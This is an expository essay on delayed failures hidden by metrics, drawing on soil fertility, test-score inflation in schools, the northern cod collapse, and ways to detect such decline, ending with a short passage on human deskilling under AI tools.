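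Insecticide use on rice fell by more than half over the next few years, while the average yield rose from about 4.0 tonnes per hectare in 1986 to 4.3 in 1990. If spraying had been keeping yields up, such a large cut should have lowered them. Returning predators may not explain all of the increase, because farmers were also adopting IR64, a new variety with better resistance. However, in field experiments elsewhere in Asia, spraying alone had caused planthopper outbreaks, which supports the predator explanation.

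### When a substitute lasts and when it only buys time

On the whole, farmers have replaced what they lost. Yields of maize, wheat and rice are far higher than they were in the 1960s. Rothamsted Research's *Maintaining wheat yields possible over many years* rejects headlines claiming that only a limited number of harvests remain. In Rothamsted's Broadbalk experiment, wheat yields have held steady or risen for nearly two centuries with either fertiliser or manure, as long as staff controlled acidity, weeds and disease.

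The rice experiment is also an extreme case. Dobermann and colleagues note that yields seem to decline less often where farmers grow two crops a year and harvest 4 to 7 tonnes from each, a system that covers about 14 million hectares in Asia. But Cassman and colleagues point out that a rising national average can hide declines in the most intensively farmed districts.

Whether a substitute can last depends partly on whether the crop needs more of it each year. If the same dose keeps producing the same yield, farmers can keep using it for as long as they can afford it. If the dose has to keep rising, as it did with potassium at the second Philippine site, the soil is still losing something and the substitute is only delaying a fall in yield. To tell whether the required dose is rising, farmers would need to compare seasons with similar weather and the same crop variety.

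Phosphorus from past applications stays in farm soil, as it did under the pines at Lidsdale, so a farmer who runs out of fertiliser has some time to find more. Past applications of nitrogen give the farmer much less time, and at Los Baños decades of them did not restore the soil's own nitrogen supply.

Substitutes can also create new needs. Rice given plenty of nitrogen grows a dense canopy of leaves, which encourages sheath blight, the fungus that the IRRI team had to start spraying against. Fertiliser also can't make up for some losses. At Broadbalk, wheat sown after a two-year break from the crop has recently yielded over 3 tonnes per hectare more than continuous wheat, mainly because the soil has fewer pests and diseases. *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK* reports that it often needs less nitrogen too.

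If a substitute fails, the damage depends on how quickly the original support can recover. Predators returned to Indonesian fields within a few seasons, and maize growers had different seed in about a year. Topsoil recovers much more slowly. If the sustainable rate of loss in the Midwest is about 0.04 millimetres a year, and soil forms no faster than that, a lost centimetre takes around 250 years to replace. Masking is therefore riskier on a Corn Belt hilltop than in a rice field, even though the hilltop's yields have shown less sign of trouble.

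New varieties are the substitute farmers are least likely to recognise as one, because each replacement looks like progress. In the Los Baños experiment, breeding raised the varieties' yield potential until about 1997, when the gains stopped. Ladha and colleagues found that from 1996 to 2017, new varieties and better management only just offset a worsening climate in the dry season. Yamaguchi, Radanielson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding rice yield gaps with crop modeling and machine learning*, found that late wet-season crops fell further short of their potential when researchers kept the same varieties for longer.

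Steady yields therefore depend on a breeding programme that keeps producing replacements. If a government cut the programme's funding, harvests would probably be unaffected for years, because farmers would still be working through the varieties already released.

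## Schools: effort moved towards the test

Teachers have limited time, and a test covers only part of what parents want a school to teach. If a district rewards higher scores, teachers may spend more time on tested material and less on everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when to expect this.

In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (t₁), which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking (t₂), which nobody can measure. The teacher earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. C(t₁, t₂) is the teacher's personal cost of effort. The model assumes that teachers enjoy some of their work, so they would teach both kinds of skill without a bonus.

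A teacher keeps adding effort on basic skills until a little more would cost as much as the bonus it earns. Thinking skills earn no bonus, so the teacher stops as soon as more effort on them becomes unpleasant. These two conditions give the effect of a bigger bonus on the untested teaching:

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of teaching becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much more tiring extra effort on one kind becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The model's assumptions make the denominator positive, so the sign of C₁₂ determines whether a bigger bonus raises or lowers effort on thinking skills. If C₁₂ is positive, doing more of one kind makes the other more tiring, and a bigger bonus lowers effort on thinking skills. If it is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier, and a bigger bonus raises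 effort on both.

Suppose a teacher with no bonus would spend 20 hours a week teaching basic skills and 20 teaching thinking skills. If C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, a bonus of 6 raises basic-skills teaching to 28 hours and cuts thinking-skills teaching to 16. If C₁₂ is −0.5 instead, the same bonus raises basic-skills teaching to 28 hours and thinking-skills teaching to 24.

A school that wants teachers to cover both tested and untested skills should pay a smaller bonus for test scores the more the two compete for a teacher's effort. In the extreme case, where the teacher cares only about total hours, any bonus would shift all the effort to the test, so the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job, so that one teacher covers the tested skills and another covers the rest.

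The same reasoning applies to a factory worker on piece rates who neglects a machine. But the worker or teacher in this model chooses a level of effort only once, so there is no lag. The model explains why teachers might neglect untested learning, but not why test scores would later fall. That would happen only if the tested skills depended on the untested ones. For example, a child who has memorised how to add fractions without understanding them may get stuck on algebra.

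### Four ways to raise a score

Teachers can move time to tested subjects from untested ones. Elementary teachers in Kentucky told researchers that they gave more time to maths or science in the grades where the state tested it. Teachers can also narrow a subject to the topics that come up most often on the test, or coach pupils for its format. Some cheat, as a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide test.

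Pupils still learn maths when a school moves an hour from history to maths, and drilling a commonly tested topic at least teaches them that topic. Coaching on a test's format teaches them little they can use elsewhere, and cheating teaches them nothing. A rise in scores could come from any of these, or from better teaching.

In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) tried to separate these explanations in Chicago. In 1996–97 the city began holding back pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade who scored below a minimum on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs. By 2000, maths scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than predicted from earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile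 to about the 62nd. Reading scores were about 0.20 standard deviations higher than predicted.

There was no comparable jump on the Illinois state test, which didn't affect promotion or probation. But this comparison may understate what pupils learned. Until the mid-1990s the state test was the one that mattered to Chicago's schools, and the city put little emphasis on the Iowa test. If teachers then switched to coaching for the Iowa test, state scores would have lost some of their earlier boost. State scores kept rising, and Jacob concedes that pupils may not have given up much in other skills.

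Jacob compared how pupils before and after the policy began answered individual maths questions on the same version of the Iowa test. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on computation and number concepts, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, interpreting data and word problems. This fits with teaching having narrowed towards the test, because the Iowa test put more weight on computation than the state test did.

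Reading gains were similar across question types but, after allowing for difficulty, were nearly twice as large on the last fifth of the test (6.7 points) as on the first fifth (3.6 points). Pupils seem to have concentrated for longer. Random guessing could explain only 10–15% of the improvement.

Gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which had no stakes. Scores in those two subjects still rose, so any shift of teaching time away from them slowed progress but didn't reverse it. Cheating by teachers increased substantially, but earlier work by Jacob and Steven Levitt found that it explained very little of the overall gain. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where low scores often didn't count against the school.

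### Gains that disappear on another test

Researchers call it *score inflation* when scores rise by more than the learning they are supposed to measure. Koretz, Linn and colleagues looked for it in a large, poor urban district that published each school's results (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991). The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools.

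The scores are in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is what an average American pupil gets seven months into third grade, which is roughly when the district held its tests. These are the maths results for the median school:

| Year | Test | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, final year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

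The official results show a dip followed by a full recovery, but on the old test schools had slipped by about four months since 1986. The old test's norms were out of date and a little too generous. After correcting for this, Koretz and colleagues estimated the 1990 gap between the two tests at about six months. Among pupils who took both, the median was at the 67th percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one.

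Low effort on a test that didn't count probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers gave another group a second version of the new test, also with nothing at stake, a few weeks after the official one, and the scores were within a month of each other. The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old test had also fallen by four months since 1986, but pupils who took both tests in 1990 got about the same grade equivalent on each.

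Teachers had probably prepared pupils for the old test while it counted, which would have inflated the 1986 figure too. The four-month fall therefore doesn't show that pupils knew less maths in 1990 than in 1986.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, argues that the evidence for score inflation is thin and relies heavily on one experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The researchers had promised the district confidentiality, which makes the result hard to check. Chicago is a useful second case because Jacob names both the city and the tests.

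Researchers have also compared states' own tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and has no consequences for their schools. Kentucky promised teachers money for better results on its state test. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, a RAND report by Koretz and Sheila Barron, found that fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while Kentucky's NAEP reading scores stayed flat.

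Some real improvement may have come later. Kentucky's fourth graders did better on the NAEP reading test in 1998 than in 1994. Critics wondered whether scores had risen because the state left more pupils with disabilities out of the sample. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

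In Texas, the share of students passing the state's eighth-grade maths exam rose from about 58% to 91% in six years, according to *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues. Two teams at RAND, an American research organisation, drew seemingly opposite conclusions from the state's NAEP results. One praised the gains. The other, in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared them with the much larger gains on the state test. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, this second team found only small NAEP gains, similar to those in the country as a whole. Coaching may not explain the whole difference between the state test and NAEP gains, because a separate review found that the Texas test became easier between 1995 and 1998.

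### Calculus professors and later courses

Giving pupils two tests in the same year can expose score inflation, but it can't show how they do later. The US Air Force Academy is a good place to study later performance because its registrar randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007 and focused on introductory calculus.

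Every calculus section had the same syllabus and exams. Each professor marked the same question for all students, so a lenient professor couldn't do much to raise their own students' grades. All students then had to take further maths and engineering courses, so those who had learned little calculus couldn't avoid the subjects that needed it.

Students of associate and full professors did worse in introductory calculus than students of lecturers, who were typically younger officers with master's degrees, but did better in the later courses. Both differences were about 0.7 standard deviations on the scale of professors' effectiveness. The pattern was similar for professors with doctorates and for those with more teaching experience.

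The effects on any one student were small. A professor one standard deviation more effective at raising calculus scores added about 0.6% of the points available in the course, and the effects on later courses were of similar size. Even so, the difference could matter to an administrator deciding whom to promote. One professor ranked last for students' results in later courses but seventh for their calculus scores and sixth in their evaluations. In general, professors with better evaluations had students who did better in calculus and worse in later courses.

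Carrell and West also argue that professors who raise current scores tend to lower later ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across all the calculus professors, the relationship was negative but not statistically significant, and the paper's estimates imply a correlation of only about −0.15. The correlation between professors' rankings on the two measures was −0.68, but those rankings use statistically adjusted estimates, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is.

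Nobody knows exactly what the professors did differently. They all saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West speculate that the less experienced ones may have kept closely to what was on it while senior colleagues taught more broadly. Students may instead have picked up different study habits.

### Evidence that higher scores help

In 2014, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff found more encouraging results for schoolteachers. They linked school records for more than a million children in a large American city to tax records. They estimated each teacher's "value added", the amount by which pupils' scores exceeded what their earlier scores and backgrounds predicted. Pupils who had a teacher one standard deviation better on this measure for one year earned about 1.3% more at age 28. These pupils were also more likely to go to college and less likely to have children as teenagers.

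The pupils' higher earnings as adults suggest that their teachers had not raised scores mainly by coaching. But little depended on value added for most of the teachers in the study. The three economists acknowledged that the relationship between value added and later earnings could weaken if schools used the measure to decide pay or dismissals.

Deming and colleagues studied the effects of high-stakes testing in Texas, which in the 1990s rated high schools by the share of tenth graders who passed its exams. A school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995 to avoid a Low-Performing rating, and this minimum rose by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. The better rating of Recognized required 70% at first and 80% from 1998. The thresholds also applied separately to large enough groups of white, Black, Hispanic and poor students, so one struggling group could lower the whole school's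 rating.

Because the thresholds rose, some year groups in a school were at risk of a different rating while others were safe. Deming and colleagues compared these groups using the records of 887,713 students. The table shows the effects on students who had failed an exam in eighth grade:

| Outcome | School trying to avoid Low-Performing | School trying to reach Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | No clear change |
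| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

These students earned an average of $14,000 a year at age 25, so the loss was about 5% and the gain about 2%. Neither kind of pressure had a clear long-term effect on students who had passed their eighth-grade exams.

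The difference probably arose because the schools had different ways of reaching their targets. Schools at risk of a Low-Performing rating tended to be large, and only 56% of their students had passed eighth-grade maths. Moving a few students into special education, where their scores didn't count, would have made little difference. These schools had to teach more maths, and their students went on to take more advanced courses. Schools close to a Recognized rating were about half the size and had an eighth-grade pass rate of 84%, so excluding a few weak students could be enough to reach the target. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education placements, the long-term harm disappeared.

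This study compares more pressure with less under the same rules, so it doesn't show whether Texas students would have been better off without the ratings. National results provide some evidence. After the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended test-based accountability to every state, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found significant gains in fourth- and eighth-grade NAEP maths. Bellwether's *The Impact of Standards-Based Accountability* (2020) notes that the gains were particularly large for low-income, Black and Latino pupils. Schools had little reason to coach pupils for NAEP, so at least some of this improvement was probably real.

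### Why the scores rarely fell later

Teaching to the test meets some of the conditions for delayed failure. Jobs, money and public ratings depended on scores, and schools rarely tracked what pupils learned outside the tests. The Chicago results also suggest that pressure narrowed what teachers taught. But in most of these cases, scores never fell below their earlier level. Chicago's gains grew between 1997 and 2000, as pupils spent more years under the policy. From 2009 to 2014, Chicago's scores rose by about two-thirds of a grade level, compared with a sixth nationally. *Test Score Growth Among Public School Students in Chicago, 2009-2014* (Reardon and Hinze-Pifer, 2017) found no sign that teaching more closely to the test explained the rise.

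The half-year fall in scores in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied looks more like a delayed failure, but it happened when the district changed tests. The change worked like a withdrawal test because it removed the benefit of preparing for a particular set of questions.

Scores may hold up because a school gets new pupils every year, whereas the workshop has to make next year's brackets on the same worn machines. If a third-grade teacher neglects problem-solving, a later teacher, a college or an employer has to deal with the consequences. The third-grade teacher's next scores come from a new class that the neglect hasn't affected.

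Most of the harm from teaching to the test is therefore ordinary Goodhart failure, in which the score stays up while the wider goal suffers. In Texas schools trying to get a Recognized rating, for example, the harm to weak students showed up years later in their earnings, which did not affect the schools' ratings.

The Air Force Academy results come closest to delayed erosion. A later engineering grade depends partly on how well a student understood calculus, so poor teaching that raises calculus grades can lower later ones. But the results don't fully establish erosion, because Carrell and West didn't test whether pressure to raise scores changed how the professors taught. The students also may never have gained the deeper understanding, in which case they had none to lose.

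Researchers could settle the question for schools by following pupils whose teachers faced different amounts of pressure. If coaching only inflates scores, coached pupils' advantage should shrink towards zero in later grades. If it also damages later learning, they should eventually score below similar pupils who had less coaching. A fading advantage alone doesn't show damage. Carrell and West cite research in which only a fifth to a half of a teacher's effect on scores lasted into the next year, yet Chetty and his colleagues found benefits in adulthood.

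Testing for delayed failure in schools would take records that link each pupil's scores to college and earnings. It would also take differences in pressure that arose for reasons unrelated to the pupils, such as the rising thresholds in Texas. Some of these records already exist. Good Reason Houston (2025) published the first analysis from a study that follows the city's public school students into college and work to find which school experiences best predict a living wage. To test for delayed failure, the researchers would also need to know how much pressure each school was under and how its teachers spent their time.

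Checking pupils' later school scores would be quicker than waiting for them to start earning. Chicago's third graders of 1997, the first to face the new rules, were due to reach eighth grade in 2002, two years after Jacob's data end.

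## Why the headline figure gives no warning, and which measurements do

Following pupils into later grades or jobs takes years, so most people judge a change by the headline figure in the first year or two. The stock model shows that this is a poor test, because a temporary gain can look the same as a lasting one at first. In the worked example, output rose by 18% as soon as the firm cut its upkeep, and it would have risen by the same amount whether the support lasted two years or fifty. A second firm could make a lasting gain of 18% by buying faster tools.

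A year later, the first firm would be producing 116% of its old output and the second 118%. If chance alone moves yearly output by 3%, nobody could tell from these figures which firm was wearing down the conditions that support its output. By year five the gap would be nearly ten points, but the first firm would still be above its old level, and its managers could blame the decline on new staff or a weak market. Managers who wrongly attribute an early gain to harder work therefore have no figure that would reveal the mistake.

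The metric can hide even more of the decline when the people whose work it measures seek out whatever is left of the conditions that support it, as happened in the cod fishery off Newfoundland.

### Northern cod

The northern cod stock lives off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *Stock Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod in 2006* (2006) reports that it weighed about 3 million tonnes in the early 1960s and about half a million by the late 1970s, after foreign fleets fished it heavily. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and tightened the quotas. The stock recovered to just over a million tonnes in the mid-1980s, then collapsed. The government closed the fishery in July 1992.

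To set a quota, scientists have to estimate how many fish there are without seeing them. One clue is the catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. If boats fished at random, half as many fish would mean half the catch rate. But skippers go where the fish are, and cod gather in dense schools even when there are few of them. Fisheries scientists call the result *hyperstability*, meaning that the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock. A common way to write it is

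catch rate = q × Nᵝ

where N is the size of the stock, q is a constant and β (beta) is below 1. If β is 0.5, losing three-quarters of the fish only halves the catch rate.

Baird, Bishop and colleagues (1992), in *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL*, report that the trawlers' catch rate rose until 1985, dipped until 1987–88 and then rose again until 1990. In 1991 it fell to its lowest level in nine years. The table gives total catch and spawning stock in thousands of tonnes, mostly from the *Report of The Special Meeting Scientific Council, 1-4 June 1992* (1992) by NAFO, the international body that manages fishing in the northwest Atlantic.

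| Year | Catch | Spawning stock, as estimated in June 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 231 | 303 |
| 1986 | 252 | 290 |
| 1987 | 235 | 299 |
| 1988 | 269 | 332 |
| 1989 | 253 | 299 |
| 1990 | 219 | 181 |
| 1991 | 171 | 110 |

Between 1988 and 1990 the spawning stock fell by 45% while the catch rate was rising.

The government also surveyed the stock every autumn. Research ships towed the same kind of net at random points within each depth zone, whether or not anyone expected fish there. These surveys also revealed the decline late. In 1990 they found far fewer cod in the northernmost of the three survey areas, but the estimate for the southernmost was the highest on record. Bishop, Murphy and colleagues (1993), in *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*, recall that scientists thought the fish had moved, and the spring 1991 assessment was fairly optimistic. In autumn 1991 the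 southern estimate was the lowest on record, and the total was half that of the year before. In 1992 scientists estimated the 1991 population at 940 million fish, and a year later they cut that estimate to 470 million.

The cod may have moved south. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, report that cod in the south became four times as dense as in the 1980s. Every index from the fishery, trawl surveys and acoustic surveys rose there while the stock as a whole declined.

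The surveys did contain an earlier sign of trouble. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* groups the survey tows by how much cod each one caught. From 1981 to 1992, the share of tows with under 100 kilograms rose from 76% to 97%, and the share with 100–500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. The share with over 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. If typical tows in these groups caught 20, 250 and 1,000 kilograms, the average tow would have fallen from 85 kilograms to 39, while a skipper who fished only the densest patches would have caught 1,000 every time. This statistic is easier to pick out after a collapse than before one, but the decline in mid-sized catches was gradual and lasted a decade.

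Inshore fishers reported that their catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets over the twelve years before the closure, according to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*. Gillnets mostly catch older fish, which were disappearing. Traps take younger fish, and total trap catches boomed almost until the closure as two large year groups of young cod passed through. Scientists couldn't calculate a catch rate for the smallest boats, which did most of the inshore fishing, because there was no usable record of their fishing effort.

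### Did the catch rates cause the collapse?

Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that reliance on commercial catch rates was one of two main causes of the overfishing. They estimated that the catch rate varied roughly with the square root of the stock. Murphy and Shelton reject both claims in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (1997). They worked for the department that had made the assessments, so they had a stake in the answer, but their objections are specific enough to check. They found that the catch rate tracked the stock reasonably well until about 1988, and that the 1988 assessment gave the survey about seven times as much weight as the catch rate. The most inflated estimate of the mid-1980s came mainly from the survey, which recorded a large jump in 1986 that later data did not support.

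Murphy and Shelton concede that the trawlers' high catch rates just before the closure contributed to the overestimates. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the stock from survey data alone and also found that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years. He found no evidence, however, that a wrong formula for converting catch rates into fish numbers had been a significant factor in the collapse. Both sides accept that the catch rate was misleading in the last few years before the closure, but they disagree about how much harm that did.

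Fishing may not explain the whole collapse. NAFO noted that Canadian trawlers fished for 63,000 hours in 1988 but only 43,500 in 1991, and its scientists suspected that unusually many fish had died of other causes or moved away. The water was also exceptionally cold. However, unreported inshore catches may have trebled during the 1980s. The northern cod case is therefore strong evidence that a metric can stay high while the conditions it depends on decline, though the evidence for what caused the decline is somewhat weaker.

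The cod recovered slowly after the fishery closed. In 2003–05 the offshore survey index was still less than 2% of its 1980s average. The government did not place the stock in its "healthy zone" until June 2026, when it also raised quotas by 55%, as the Newfoundland radio station VOCM reported in *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased* (2026).

### Measuring the support, and how long a decline takes to show

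Measuring the support itself can give warning, but only if someone knows what the support is and which aspect of it matters. At Los Baños, for instance, tests of organic matter would have suggested that the soil was improving. Someone also has to act on the results, which managers at Texas City often failed to do.

Even with a good measure, it may take years to distinguish a decline from noise. In 1992, Baird and colleagues could not tell whether the previous autumn's low reading reflected a real decline or was a fluke, like the high reading of 1986.

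Suppose a skill falls by 1 point a year, and an employer tests it once a year with a standard deviation of 3 points around the true value. The employer fits a straight line to n readings. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the slope is

SE = σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of a reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline with the usual 5% test, the true slope must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. That means an SE of 0.357 or less.

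With nine readings the SE is 3 × √(12/720) = 0.387, and the chance of detection is about 73%. With ten it is 3 × √(12/990) = 0.330, and the chance rises to 86%. So the employer needs about ten readings. The tenth comes nine years after the first, by which time the skill has fallen by 9 points.

| Standard deviation of a reading | Readings needed | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 14 |
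| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 5 |

Halving the noise saves four years and four points. These figures assume the employer already knows how noisy the test is. If the employer has to estimate the noise from the same few readings, the number of readings needed rises to eleven at the original noise level and seven at half that level.

Testing four times as many people halves the noise if each person's score varies independently. It doesn't reduce errors that affect everyone at once, such as an unusually hard exam paper. The 1986 cod survey probably had an error of this kind, since its estimates were too high across the stock, and towing the net more often in the same weeks might not have removed it. Testing every quarter would also help, since 24 quarterly readings with independent errors of 3 points do about as well as six yearly readings with errors of 1.5 points.

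### Long-term plots and untreated controls

A control group can remove some of the shared error, because a hard exam paper or a dry summer affects both groups. Suppose three-quarters of the variance in the yearly readings is shared. The difference between the treated group and the control then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points instead of 3, and eight readings are enough. If none of the variance is shared, subtracting the control increases the noise.

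Foresters have some of the longest controlled records. *Maintenance of long-term experiments for unique insights into forest growth dynamics* (Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues, 2018) reviews European plots measured for decades, some since 1848. Many experiments include an unthinned plot to show how much wood the site can carry. Ordinary forest inventories rarely contain one, because foresters avoid extreme treatments on land they manage for profit.

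The plots also record the trees that people removed, and counting these can change which treatment looks best. An unthinned stand holds the most standing timber, but a moderately thinned one may have produced more in total. Researchers can't work out that total later from growth rings, because the felled trees are gone. Pretzsch and colleagues add that the ranking of treatments often changes after the trees' early years, so researchers may pick the wrong one from a short trial.

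The oldest experiments are statistically weak because they usually had only one plot of each treatment at a site. If the unthinned plot had better soil, researchers could separate the effect of the soil from the effect of thinning only by comparing many sites. An untreated plot can also change over time, as the unfertilised rice plots did.

Long-term plots mostly fail because people stop looking after them. They take land out of normal use, cost money every year and produce few early results that a funder can show. Some administrators now argue that national inventories make the plots unnecessary. Evans, whose Swaziland measurements are arguably the best record of three successive tree crops on the same ground, warned in 1997 that tighter research budgets would make such records harder to keep. The plots also have to be set up again after every felling, often by someone who was not there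 for the last one. An organisation that wants to keep a control group for twenty years should probably fund it separately from the managers whose decisions it will test.

### Audit tests

An audit test is a second measure of the same goal, one that nobody has been trying to raise. The cod surveys were audit tests, because the research ships gained nothing by finding more fish, and so was the old test that Koretz and colleagues gave in schools in 1990. If scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations on the rewarded test and by 0.1 on an audit test of the same skills, about two-thirds of the gain is probably specific to the rewarded test.

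That calculation depends on the two tests covering the same skills equally well and on people trying equally hard on both. An audit test also has to stay unrewarded, because staff will prepare for it too once a manager's bonus depends on it. It is therefore safer to test a small random sample, change the questions and avoid ranking individuals.

Audits are better at catching an inflated metric than a delayed failure. During the workshop's good year, an inspector could measure every bracket and find nothing wrong, because the wear was in the bearings. To catch such wear, an audit has to test something that depends more heavily on the supporting condition than the metric does. The later engineering courses at the Air Force Academy provided such a test for calculus.

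### Withdrawal tests

A withdrawal test is useful when a substitute is keeping the metric up. If the foreman cancels overtime for a fortnight and output drops from 4,000 brackets a week to 3,800, the drop may only reflect the lost hours. If output drops to 3,400 in the same test a year later, the machines are probably wearing out. The foreman therefore has to repeat the test under similar conditions, because the trend matters more than the size of any one drop.

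It is hard to choose the right length for the test. Phosphate from old applications fed the pines at Lidsdale for a further rotation, so a one-year test there would have shown no dependence. In other cases, performance dips for a few days because people have to change their routine. Measuring for longer separates that dip from a lasting loss, but a long test can change what it measures. Staff who work unaided for three months, for example, will regain some of their skill.

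Withdrawing a substitute also reduces output, and for some substitutes it would be dangerous. Withdrawing it from only a few randomly chosen people, fields or weeks, and comparing them with others that keep it, is safer and loses less output. An employer could test staff who use an AI tool in the same way. A surprise test measures ordinary readiness better than one people have practised for, though it needs a backup in case the unaided work goes badly.

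### Predicting the long run from the short run

Economists can estimate long-term effects without waiting for them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one. The researcher first uses older data that include both to estimate the average long-term outcome for each combination of short-term outcomes. The researcher then runs a new experiment, measures everyone's short-term outcomes, uses them to predict the long-term outcome, and compares the predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

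In a job-training experiment in California, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. This estimate had a standard error 35% smaller than the one based on all nine years of data.

The method requires the link between S and Y to be the same in the old data and the new experiment. It also assumes that the treatment affects Y only through S, so that Y is independent of the treatment once S is known. For job training this is plausible, since people who get and keep work early tend to go on working.

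Depletion violates this assumption. Suppose that in the older data, firms with unusually high output had well-kept machines and kept about the same lead for twenty years. A new firm cuts upkeep and is producing 16% more after a year. The surrogate index predicts a lasting gain of about 16%, but in the stock model, output after twenty years is 4% below its old level. If one firm's output is high because its machines are good and another's is equally high because it skipped servicing, their later output will differ, so the treatment still matters after S is known.

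Adding the condition of the machines to S would correct the prediction in this model. Output and capability together show how the firm is dividing its hours, and if it keeps to that division, they determine everything that follows. But the older data would have to include firms that had cut upkeep, along with measurements of their machines' condition. Athey and colleagues also suggest checking the index against later outcomes as they arrive. In the stock model, this check would expose the error by year five, when output is 9% above its old level instead of 16%. The check would not help in the workshop, where output holds steady until the machines jam.

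### Early-warning signals

Some researchers have looked for warnings in how a metric fluctuates. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the theory behind one such sign, *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of tipping threshold.

If a share φ (phi) of each disturbance remains after one period, then

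xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + noise

where x is the distance from the normal level. The correlation between one reading and the next is φ, and the variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by (1 − φ²). If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes 6.6 periods to fade by half instead of one, and the standard deviation of the readings doubles. An observer could therefore see the metric becoming more variable and more sluggish while its average stayed the same.

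Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested this on a whole lake. Over three years they gradually added largemouth bass to a lake full of small fish until the bass took over the food web, and they monitored a neighbouring lake as a control. The warning signals appeared in the treated lake more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment, Pace, Batt and colleagues (2017) added nutrients to a lake and stopped when the signals crossed a limit set in advance. The algae declined, while a lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom.

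These results are impressive, but the researchers knew which change was coming and what to measure. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show how easily people can find false warnings in historical records. They simulated systems that were not deteriorating and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. The usual statistics signalled an approaching threshold in these systems more often than they should have. A run of bad luck that causes a collapse also looks like slow recovery, so studying only systems that collapsed makes the signals seem more reliable than they are.

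A sudden shock can also push a stable system over its threshold without any slowing beforehand, as happened to the simulated firm that never recovered from a 30% fall in revenue.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested early warning signals on plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few transitions of the kind the theory describes, and most of the indicators did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, but a recent machine-learning model did poorly.

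The signals are even less suited to the simplest kind of delayed failure. The stock model with a fixed division of hours has no threshold, and capability recovers from a small disturbance at the same rate, 1/τ, however far it has eroded. Where a threshold exists, an organisation would still need far more data than most headline figures provide. An autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from ten yearly readings has a standard error of about 0.27, so even a rise to 0.8 could easily be chance.

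## Human skill under AI assistance

An AI tool can keep a headline figure up, much as fertiliser keeps up a yield. A clinic whose doctors use AI to spot growths may find more of them while the doctors get worse at spotting growths unaided. *Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken over part of it. The doctors' unaided skill is a support if the clinic still needs it to catch the tool's mistakes or to carry on when the tool fails.

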